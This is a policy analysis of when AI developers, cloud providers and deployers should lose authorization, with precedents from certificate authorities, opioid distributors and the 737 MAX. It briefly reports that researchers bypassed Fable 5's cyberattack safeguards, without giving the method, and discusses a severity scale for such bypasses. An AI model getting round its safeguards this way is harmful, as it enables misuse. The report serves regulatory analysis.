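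PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act left most deployers outside its direct scope. The sponsors did this on purpose. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin defends a targeted approach that covers only a handful of companies.

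The break-in at Hugging Face supports his view, because it involved no deployer and only rules on the developer could have prevented it. The Food and Drug Administration, meanwhile, probably knows more than the Commerce Department about how a chatbot should respond to a user who reports chest pain.

The split fails when an ordinary harm starts in the model. If one laboratory's model plays down chest pain in 41 firms' products, states can penalize the clinics and the FDA can act against each product, but the bill gives the Commerce Department no emergency power to make the laboratory repair the model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, similarly argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Developers must report four kinds of incident, three of which require no harm, but the power to suspend applies only at the level of catastrophe.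 Trahan's November revision includes ordered corrections, but these would close the gap only if they also applied to smaller harms.

Platform providers are the least likely to be shut down. The current federal proposals would not cover a cloud company that ignored complaints from nine clinics unless it also trained frontier models. The three state laws mostly concern those who treat patients or sell them AI services.

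Some critics want stricter rules for developers as well. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government instead of by AI companies. A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have agencies sort models into hazard levels, as they already do with nuclear facilities, and require stronger safeguards at higher levels.

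### The dispute over state laws

The hardest political question is whether federal rules should override state ones. The forerunner bill, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI's president, Brad Carson, replied that this would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

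Supporters of an override say that developers need one set of rules, and that the federal rules would build on what the states have done. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the June draft as raising leading state laws to national standards. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI proposed much the same in June under the name "reverse federalism". OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since it would otherwise have to follow several states' laws.

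The sponsors then narrowed the override. The July bill bars states from putting new duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the main targets. According to Capitol Releases, the change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft. But ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The July version also drops the three-year limit, so the narrower override would last indefinitely.

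The dispute matters less for deployers than its intensity suggests. The July bill lets states keep regulating the use of AI and expressly protects laws on children's safety, so a state could still act against the maker of a talking teddy bear. The override mainly affects who can act against a laboratory if the federal government does nothing. State attorneys general could sue developers for federal penalties, but only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would let states adopt stronger protections, while the Senate draft would override state AI laws.

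### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also lose authorization over a disagreement with a customer. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic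 asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning is in tension with the case for holding developers responsible, which depends partly on their power to change and restrict a model after release. If a developer can lose government customers because it has that power, it has a reason to give some of it up. The dispute also discourages developers from limiting what customers do, although OpenAI was able to cut off FoloToy because it had such limits.

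### China's two steps

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots, the company must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Filing works much like a licence. Under TC260-003, a technical document issued in 2024 to guide these assessments, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must acceptably answer at least 90 per cent of a random sample of 1,000. Most of the risks listed in the document concern political or otherwise illegal content, though it also covers unreliable answers in medical services.

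A company that only connects its application to a model already on file just has to register the application with the CAC's local office. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications. The clinic firm would normally only have to register, but it would probably need its own filing if it fine-tuned the model.

The best-known removals have involved user-facing products. In 2024 the regulator in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, made an AI writing website suspend its text generator for 15 days after it produced prohibited content. In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first stage of a national campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and AI agents. Officials can act against a small application without restricting the model behind it, which limits the disruption to other users but leaves any fault in the model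 unfixed.

A model can also lose its filing. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, whose filing procedure the 2023 measures borrow, let the CAC revoke a filing that a company obtained with false documents, and cancel one if the company loses its business licence. Neither set of rules covers what then happens to the applications registered on top of the model. In practice, their registrations probably could not remain valid, because each depends on a connection to a filed model. The CAC also requires applications to display the name and number of the model they use, which would help officials find every affected product. The clinic firm would then have to connect to another filed model and probably update its registration before patients could use the chatbot again.

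## Who lost authorization in other industries with layered licences?

Web security, drug distribution and aviation had layered licences long before AI did. Companies in these industries rely on one another's authorizations, and after serious failures, browser makers and regulators had to choose which company would lose its authorization.

### Symantec and the certificates issued in its name

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks that the site belongs to the bank. The bank proves this with a certificate, a digital file signed by a company called a certificate authority. Google, Mozilla and other browser makers keep lists of the "root" authorities they trust. A root authority can let other companies issue certificates too, and browsers accept those certificates as if the root had issued them.

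A root authority is therefore responsible for everyone it allows to issue certificates in its name. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record of the browser maker's investigation, describes how Symantec, a security company that ran several root authorities, had vouched for a US government certificate network. Mozilla considered Symantec technically responsible for every certificate the network issued, even though Symantec had no control over them.

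Symantec also let four partner companies check applicants and issue certificates under its roots. According to Symantec's *Issue T*, an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, exposed suspicious certificates from one of these partners, the Korean company CrossCert, in January 2017. Investigators confirmed that 127 certificates had been wrongly issued. Some were for web addresses that CrossCert had never checked. A criminal who holds such a certificate can impersonate the real site. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides.

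Symantec replied that its staff had taken no part in checking these applicants, and it blamed an auditor for missing the problems. But Symantec had supervised its partners through audits that it did not read closely. Mozilla found that CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, and that Symantec did not notice until 2017. Symantec's own staff had also spent years issuing test certificates for addresses that belonged to other companies, including Google.

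In March 2017 Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Google said that at least 30,000 had been wrongly issued, according to CircleID (2017), and Symantec objected strongly. Symantec's four partners had issued about that many in total, so Google was apparently counting every certificate whose checks it could not rely on, while Symantec counted proven errors.

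The browser makers settled on a plan in July. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) sets out the stages:

1. From December 2017, Chrome would not accept new certificates from Symantec's old systems.
2. In April 2018, it would reject those issued before June 2016.
3. In October 2018, it would reject nearly all the rest.

Mozilla planned similar steps for Firefox. Website owners lost nothing if they replaced their certificates in time, and they could buy new ones from any trusted authority. Symantec could have rebuilt its systems while an independent company issued certificates for it, but it sold the business to a rival, DigiCert.

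Chrome made an exception for a few companies that issued certificates under Symantec's roots but ran their own audited systems. The exempt companies probably included Google and Apple, which Mozilla lists as the last two members of one such programme. Sparing careful partners was reasonable, but Google, which makes Chrome, was judging Symantec after Symantec had authorized it to issue certificates.

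The rule for root authorities would suit an AI company that lets partners approve customers on its behalf. If a cloud company allowed a reseller to vet medical customers and never checked the reseller's work, it should be held responsible for the reseller's mistakes. The rule suits ordinary customers less well, because the clinic firm doesn't approve anyone on the laboratory's behalf. Certificates are also easier to check and replace than models. Ayer could find bad certificates because authorities publish logs of what they issue, whereas a chatbot's conversations are private. A new certificate does the same job as the old one, but a firm that changes models has to test its chatbot again, so a staged withdrawal of a model would need to leave time for testing.

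### Drug distributors and suspicious orders

Distributors of opioid painkillers buy from manufacturers and sell to pharmacies. In the United States, distributors and pharmacies both need a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A distributor must also run a system that detects suspicious orders, such as those that are unusually large or frequent, or far from the customer's normal pattern.

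Under Judge Pillard's opinion in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), a distributor must report a suspicious order to the DEA unless an investigation removes the suspicion. Slight evidence is enough to make an order suspicious. After reporting the order, the distributor can refuse to ship it, or investigate and ship only if it finds that the pills are unlikely to reach the black market.

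Cardinal Health, one of the largest American drug distributors, had 28 registered warehouses. The DEA suspended the registrations of three in late 2007, including one in Lakeland, Florida, for about ten months. Cardinal paid $34 million and promised better controls. But by 2012 Lakeland's four biggest pharmacy customers were receiving 50 times as much oxycodone, a strong opioid, as its other retail customers, according to RAPS's *Judge Stops Company's Drug Shipments in Florida* (2012).

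On 2 February 2012 the DEA suspended Lakeland again, this time using its power to suspend before a hearing when it finds an imminent danger. Cardinal won a temporary order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia the next day but lost at the end of the month. In *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder* (2012), the judge noted that Cardinal could still ship from its other warehouses. Lakeland served 2,500 pharmacies and hospitals in three states, and Pharmaceutical Commerce reported that Cardinal was preparing to supply them from Mississippi.

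Cardinal settled that May. In the DEA's *Administrative Memorandum of Agreement*, it admitted that some of its checks on pharmacies had been inadequate and accepted a suspension of Lakeland's registration until May 2014. It also agreed to inspect pharmacies that placed suspicious orders, to send the DEA monthly sales data, and to have two people approve any increase in a large customer's limit for certain drugs. The DEA returned the registration on time. The DEA's *United States Reaches $34 Million Settlement With Cardinal Health For Civil Penalties* (2016) announced a further $34 million penalty for the same failures, plus $10 million for a subsidiary's failures. The $34 million was about eight days of Cardinal's 2011 profit, which was more than $1.5 billion.

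The pharmacies lost authorizations too. Two of the four gave up their registrations, and the DEA suspended the registrations of the other two, both CVS branches.

Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller distributor, lost its right to sell any controlled drugs. After earlier failures, it had paid $500,000 in 2009 and installed a program that held any order that took a pharmacy above its highest monthly total from the previous six months. Its employees then deleted held orders, or reduced them until they passed, without telling the DEA. One pharmacy said its orders were large because it served two small nursing homes, and Masters did not record the homes' names. Employees filled other orders "with reservation" but did not report them.

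The DEA began proceedings in August 2013. An administrative judge found only one breach and advised against revocation, but the DEA's acting head disagreed and revoked Masters' registration in September 2015. The appeals court upheld that decision in 2017. The DEA never had to decide whether Masters had shipped pills it should have held back, because the failure to report was enough to justify revocation. Even cutting an order broke the rule, because it hid from the DEA how many pills the pharmacy had tried to buy.

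A cloud company could have a similar duty to report signs of misuse, such as a sudden run of requests for malicious software. But it would have to know what was normal for each customer, which would take more vetting than PIRG found at most AI companies. The duty would also do little about careless products. A distributor can count pills, but a cloud company would see much the same traffic from a chatbot that mishandles chest pain as from a safe one.

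Masters is more useful as a precedent for the cloud company that ignored complaints from nine clinics. Under a comparable rule, the company could lose an authorization for failing to pass the complaints on, even if nobody had proved what caused the patient's injury.

### Did closing suppliers reduce harm or move it?

Donahoe, in *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, studied 540 prescribers, pharmacies and distribution warehouses that the authorities shut down between 2006 and 2014. For every 100 doses that a closed warehouse would have sent to a county, the county's supply fell by only 38, because pharmacies bought from other distributors. That estimate depends on the method, and two simpler calculations give larger falls.

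The pharmacies that most resembled those the DEA had closed could rarely switch distributors. The riskiest tenth replaced only 5 of every 100 doses they lost. Closing a distributor therefore did the most damage to the pharmacies regulators worried about most, while most ordinary pharmacies found another supplier. Donahoe attributes this to how few distributors were willing to serve the riskiest pharmacies. A cut-off AI customer would face the same difficulty only if other suppliers also turned it away.

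The evidence on closing pharmacies is mixed. Donahoe finds that supply in the county fell by more than the closed pharmacy had been selling, perhaps because neighbouring pharmacies became more cautious. Economist Adam Soliman says in *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (American Economic Association, 2025) that sales rose in places a little further away and cancelled out the local fall. Both findings could be right, because Donahoe looked for replacement sales only within the same county.

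Closing doctors' practices worked better. *Disrupting drug markets* (Soliman, 2025) finds that action against a single doctor cut a county's opioid dispensing by 10 per cent, and that the decline grew over time. Some users switched to heroin, and heroin deaths rose by half, but prescription opioid deaths fell by two for each extra heroin death.

Donahoe detects no rise in heroin deaths, but his estimates rule out only a rise larger than about 54 per cent of the fall in prescription deaths. Soliman estimates a rise equal to 50 per cent of that fall, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both find that total overdose deaths fell, and Donahoe estimates that the closures prevented 5,948 deaths. A study of West Virginia, *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, suggests that falling shipments helped shift deaths towards illegal opioids. An AI firm that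 loses a hosted model might similarly turn to an open-weight copy with weaker safeguards, although nobody has measured how often this happens.

Because closures were rare, they reduced the national opioid supply by only about 4 per cent, and almost half of all counties saw no effect. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general criticized the DEA for responding slowly and for using a key enforcement tool less as deaths rose, Medical Xpress (2019) reported. Higham and Bernstein of *The Washington Post* describe how members of Congress allied with the distributors had already weakened the DEA's powers by securing a law in April 2016 that made it much harder to suspend a large drug company.

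### The grounding of the 737 MAX

An airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design and then certifies each finished aircraft, and the airline needs its own operating certificate. The FAA had long let Boeing employees do part of this work on its behalf.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one at a time. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS.

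After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to such a failure but let the aircraft keep flying. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The European Union followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

The grounding applied to every aircraft of that type, whoever owned it. Airlines kept their operating licences and could fly their other planes, though they had to cancel many flights. Regulators didn't have to settle how much blame belonged to Boeing, the pilots or maintenance crews before grounding the aircraft.

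The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, on these conditions:

- New software had to compare both sensors and limit how often and how strongly MCAS could act.
- Airlines had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight with each aircraft.
- Pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator.

European regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

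After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing kept its approvals to design and build aircraft, but in November 2019 the FAA took back the job of certifying each new MAX. It returned part of that work only in September 2025, when the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Xtra Aerospace, a much smaller company, lost more. The Florida repair shop had worked on the faulty sensor in the Lion Air plane, and the FAA revoked its repair certificate in October 2019. Boeing's design contributed to both crashes, but the sensor Xtra had worked on played no part in the Ethiopian one.

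After the FAA took back the approvals from Boeing, it still certified an unsafe aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because the aircraft had left Boeing's factory with four bolts missing. A final inspection can miss a fault hidden behind a cabin wall, and a regulator that tested only finished chatbots would likewise miss some faults.

The 737 MAX also shows why blaming a supplier can be a weak excuse. Sensors sometimes fail, and Boeing had chosen a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the plane's nose to be pushed down.

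Grounding a type of aircraft is a good pattern for dealing with the model that plays down chest pain in 41 firms' products. A regulator could stop medical use of that version everywhere while the firms and clinics kept their own licences. This would be harder than grounding aircraft because nobody has a full list of the products built on a model, let alone of downloaded copies, whereas every airliner is on a national register. A general-purpose model also has many users whom the fault does not affect, while an aircraft has one main use.

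### Whose lapse did the upstream company pay for?

| | Symantec | Opioid distributors | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could see the failure | Anyone who searched the public logs | The distributor, from its orders | Boeing and, after the first crash, the FAA |
| Substitutes for customers | Certificates from any rival | Other distributors, except for the riskiest pharmacies | Other aircraft, in limited numbers |
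| What the upstream company answered for | Its partners' errors and its own lapses | Its own poor checks and failure to report | Its own design |
| What it lost | Browsers' trust in its certificates | Cardinal: one warehouse's registration; Masters: its whole registration | The right to certify new 737 MAX aircraft |
| For how long | Permanently | Cardinal: two years; Masters: no set end | Almost six years, then partly restored |

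Only Symantec lost authorization for other companies' mistakes, and those companies were using a power that Symantec had given them. The DEA acted against the registrations of Cardinal and Masters because the distributors had ignored warning signs in their own records, not simply because pharmacies misused the drugs. These precedents give little support for suspending a laboratory over a customer's instructions that it could not have known about, but more for suspending one that ignored warnings about that customer.

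The availability of substitutes does not explain how quickly the authorities acted. Browser makers gave website owners months to replace their certificates, although this was easy to do. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within three days of its second crash, even though airlines had few spare aircraft, because another crash could have killed hundreds of people.

Whether customers could switch to another supplier may help explain how much the largest companies lost. Masters and Xtra lost whole authorizations, while Cardinal kept 27 warehouses and Boeing kept building aircraft. Symantec was also large, but its customers could get the same service elsewhere, so browser makers could remove it permanently without disrupting the web.

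## What happens to other users when a model is withdrawn?

An AI model is harder for a business to replace than a certificate is for a website. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer at once, including those who had done nothing wrong.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

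On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

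Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable began to return the next day.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In July the head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.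 He also said other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The order therefore followed a fear of misuse. No one had reported an injury from any product built on either model, and Anthropic said that no bypass disclosed to it had led to harm. The case is little help in deciding which company should answer for an accident, but it is good evidence of how a withdrawal affects other users.

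Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It again supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts.

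Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, objected to the restrictions, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift them. Export-control specialists questioned whether the law applied, because customers use the models remotely and nothing leaves the country. But critics quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

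*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the conditions in the letter that ended the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

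### What customers lost

The software platform GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June and apologized to users, who could still choose other Claude models. Companies that had connected Fable to their own software had to find and reroute each connection. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned them to check customer contracts, data rules and industry regulations before switching to a substitute. Allied countries lost some capacity for cyber operations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

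These accounts describe interruptions and extra work but give no figures for losses. Fable had been public for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model in use for a year would probably have done far more damage.

The repair also inconvenienced customers. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions that some users complained the model had become worse.

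American customers lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones. A company that verifies its customers can obey an order that covers only some of them without cutting off the rest, which is another reason to vet customers when they open an account.

### Why regulators may hesitate

A few developers supply a very large number of businesses. Birchall (2026) reports in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* that Anthropic alone has over 300,000 business customers. The European Union gets more than 80 per cent of its digital products and infrastructure from abroad. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken seriously the possibility of the United States cutting off access. These figures are not market shares, and a business may have accounts with several developers. But Cen and colleagues warn that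 when a few companies control what others need, a local failure can spread through the whole system.

When a regulator suspends a widely used model, it harms many deployers that took every reasonable precaution. Those deployers and their customers will complain, and if the regulator is likely to back down, the model's developer has less reason to spend money on avoiding a suspension. A developer may therefore feel safer from suspension as more businesses come to depend on its model.

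The June order is weak evidence that the government would act the same way over bad medical advice, because it targeted a new model with working substitutes and addressed a national security risk. The threat of government action is still more believable than it was in May, since the government acted within three days of the release and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

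A believable threat also improves safety only if the developer knows how to avoid it. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it. If that is true, Anthropic lost access to its customers after doing what a careful developer should do, and its rivals would learn to fear releasing models rather than to test them better. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) predicted that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model.

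### When every product has the same fault

Supporters of withdrawing the model reply that its large number of users is also a reason to act. If a model gives dangerous advice in every product built on it, suspending the deployers one by one is slow, and new firms keep launching products with the same fault. They add that a deployer loses little that it was entitled to keep when a regulator stops it from selling a dangerous product, even if the danger came from its supplier.

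When a fault affects every user, the model's popularity is no reason to leave it running, because doubling the number of users doubles both the harm and the lost service. The decision is harder when a fault affects only a small share of users. If it affects only clinics, for example, the harm grows with the number of clinics, but a full withdrawal also cuts off law firms, schools and everyone else, so the lost service grows with the total number of users.

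### Withdrawing less than the whole model

A regulator or developer can often stop the harm without withdrawing the model. The most precise measure is to block one use. The laboratory could close its medical accounts or filter out medical questions, much as regulators grounded the 737 MAX while airlines flew their other planes. But the laboratory has to recognize the use to block it, and any filter will miss some dangerous requests and stop some harmless ones.

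A freeze on new customers stops the fault from spreading to more products without disrupting existing users. It also slows the laboratory's growth, which gives it a reason to act quickly. But patients of the 41 existing firms remain in danger, and the freeze favours those firms over competitors that haven't yet launched. The government used a related measure in June when it limited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to approved organizations. Limiting access to trusted users makes sense when the fear is deliberate misuse, but it doesn't stop a model from giving bad advice to honest people. Critics also complained that the government chose the trusted companies unfairly and opaquely.

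If the fault appeared in the latest version, the laboratory can roll the model back to the previous one, which most deployers will already have tested their products on. This works only if the laboratory has kept the old version running and that version doesn't have the same fault.

Announcing a shutdown date in advance gives users time to switch. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop six models from Copilot on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each. A month's notice is reasonable for routine retirement of outdated models, but it is a long time to keep a dangerous model available. Each suggested replacement for a Claude or Gemini model came from the same developer, so it would have been little use if that developer had lost its authorization.

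Compensation doesn't end the interruption, but it changes who pays for it. If the laboratory caused the fault, making it pay deployers for lost service gives it a stronger reason to prevent another fault and lets the regulator act with less fear of ruining small firms. If the government made a mistake, it should pay. A fallback supplier reduces the loss itself. After the June order, Gartner (2026) advised companies to build systems that can work with more than one model.

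Choosing between these measures requires some agreement on how serious a fault is. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for bypassed safeguards. It would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. A government could reserve full withdrawal for the highest scores, but it should not leave the scoring to the companies whose models could be withdrawn.

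### An example with 1,000 deployers

Suppose a laboratory supplies a model to 1,000 deployers, 41 of which sell medical chatbots. The newest version understates the danger of chest pain, and each medical chatbot causes an average of one $500,000 emergency every 50 days, or $10,000 of harm a day. Each deployer's service is worth $1,000 a day. The laboratory needs 20 days to repair the model, and a deployer needs ten days to test and switch to another developer's model.

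The regulator could stop the model immediately or choose one of three narrower measures:

- It blocks medical use. The filter misses a twentieth of the harm, the medical firms lose ten days of service, and false alarms cost the other firms 1 per cent of their service until the repair.
- It orders a rollback. The old version is sound and takes two days to restore, but is worth a tenth less to every deployer.
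- It orders a shutdown in ten days, which gives everyone time to switch.

| Measure | Harm avoided | Service lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate withdrawal | $8.2 million | $10 million | −$1.8 million |
| Block on medical use | $7.8 million | $0.6 million | $7.2 million |
| Rollback | $7.4 million | $1.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Shutdown after ten days | $4.1 million | None | $4.1 million |

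Immediate withdrawal prevents the most harm, but its drawbacks outweigh that benefit, so a laboratory might reasonably doubt that the regulator would order it. The laboratory would not doubt that the regulator would order a block on medical use.

How the options rank depends on how many products share the fault. Immediate withdrawal is better than doing nothing if more than 50 products have it. Each day of notice saves $1 million of service, but if more than 100 products have the fault, that day also allows more than $1 million of harm. If all 1,000 products had it, immediate withdrawal would prevent $200 million of harm for the same $10 million of lost service.

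If every deployer kept a tested fallback and could switch in two days, immediate withdrawal would cost $2 million in lost service instead of $10 million, and its net benefit would be $6.2 million. Requiring fallback plans therefore makes a regulator's threats to withdraw a model more believable. The plans could still fail if all 1,000 firms moved to the same rival and it lacked the computers to serve them.

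The totals also don't show who bears each loss. Patients suffer the harm, while businesses that have nothing to do with medicine bear most of the loss of service. Many people would accept more than a dollar of lost business to prevent a dollar of injury, and a regulator that agreed would withdraw the model sooner.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Most of these measures work only if the laboratory or a cloud company runs the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off the copies, add a filter to them or replace them with an older version. People who have the weights can repost them after a hub deletes the model's page, and even slight fine-tuning changes the digital fingerprint that would identify them.

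Several sanctions remain:

- Model hubs can remove the model and the modified copies they recognize.
- Cloud companies can refuse to run it for customers.
- Regulators can suspend products built on it, and marketplaces can delist them.
- Courts can award damages against the developer, and a government with the legal power could stop it from publishing its next model.

How well these sanctions work depends on who has the copies. A firm that downloaded a faulty model for use in clinics needs its medical-device clearance, so it would probably stop using the model if the regulator told it to. If the developer published a corrected version, the firm would have good reason to install it. For carelessly made products, these sanctions can be almost as effective as a recall. But a criminal who wants the model for cyberattacks has no clearance to lose and can run it on private machines.

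The same problem arose in the dispute over Fable. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. So if that result was dangerous, people could still get it from other models after Fable was switched off. Isaac Harris, who runs a nonprofit on AI and national security, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

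Repeated withdrawals could also push honest customers towards open weights. A European company that lost Fable over a weekend might prefer a weaker model that no government can switch off. That would protect the company from the next order, but nobody could correct its copy if the model turned out to be faulty. A regulator has the most power over open weights before publication, when a delay takes nothing away from existing users and there are no copies to track down.

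## What should it take to get authorization back?

FoloToy put its teddy bear back on sale after running its own week-long audit, and Anthropic got Fable 5 back partly by agreeing to look for and fix security risks. A company that has lost an authorization has an incentive to say it has fixed the fault, so someone else should check. How much they need to check depends on what went wrong.

### Retest the part that failed

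If the clinic firm's instructions caused the bad advice about chest pain, testers need to examine only that firm's chatbot, because no other product contained those instructions. Retesting the laboratory's model would needlessly delay its other customers. If a cloud company accepted customers it should have refused, the fault lies in its procedures. Auditors could read a sample of its customer files and send it fake applications, as PIRG did. A defect in the model calls for the widest retest, because a repair that works on the model alone may fail once a customer adds its own instructions.

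| Cause of the failure | What testers examine | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's instructions | The firm's chatbot | Firm |
| The cloud company's vetting | How it checks and monitors customers | Cloud company |
| The laboratory's model | The model and a sample of products built on it | Laboratory |
| Model and instructions together | The chatbot with both repairs in place | Firm and laboratory, by their share of the failure |

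The sample of products has to be fairly large. Suppose the repaired model still fails in four of the 41 medical chatbots. If testers pick ten at random, they have a 31 per cent chance of missing all four. Picking 20 cuts that to 6 per cent. They could do better by starting with the firms that fine-tuned the model or gave it unusual instructions.

Testers also need to know what the company changed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that companies record which safety measures they considered and why they chose the ones they used. From this record, a tester could see whether the company had dealt with emergencies in general or had only blocked the one reply that caused the complaint.

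### Who should choose the tester

The company should pay for the retest but should not pick the tester. The best evidence for keeping that choice from the company comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hire the auditors who measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those working under the usual system to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories polluted less. The economists changed several things together, so the choice of auditor may account for only part of the improvement.

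A regulator could copy the arrangement by assigning a tester from an approved list and billing the company. If the retest follows a fault in the laboratory's model, the laboratory should also pay to test its customers' products. Otherwise 41 small firms would each pay to check a repair that none of them could have made.

### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose the regulator wants the chatbot to mishandle fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations about chest pain. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

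(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Twenty clean conversations therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent (the shortcut is slightly off for so few trials). A thousand rule out rates above 0.3 per cent. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

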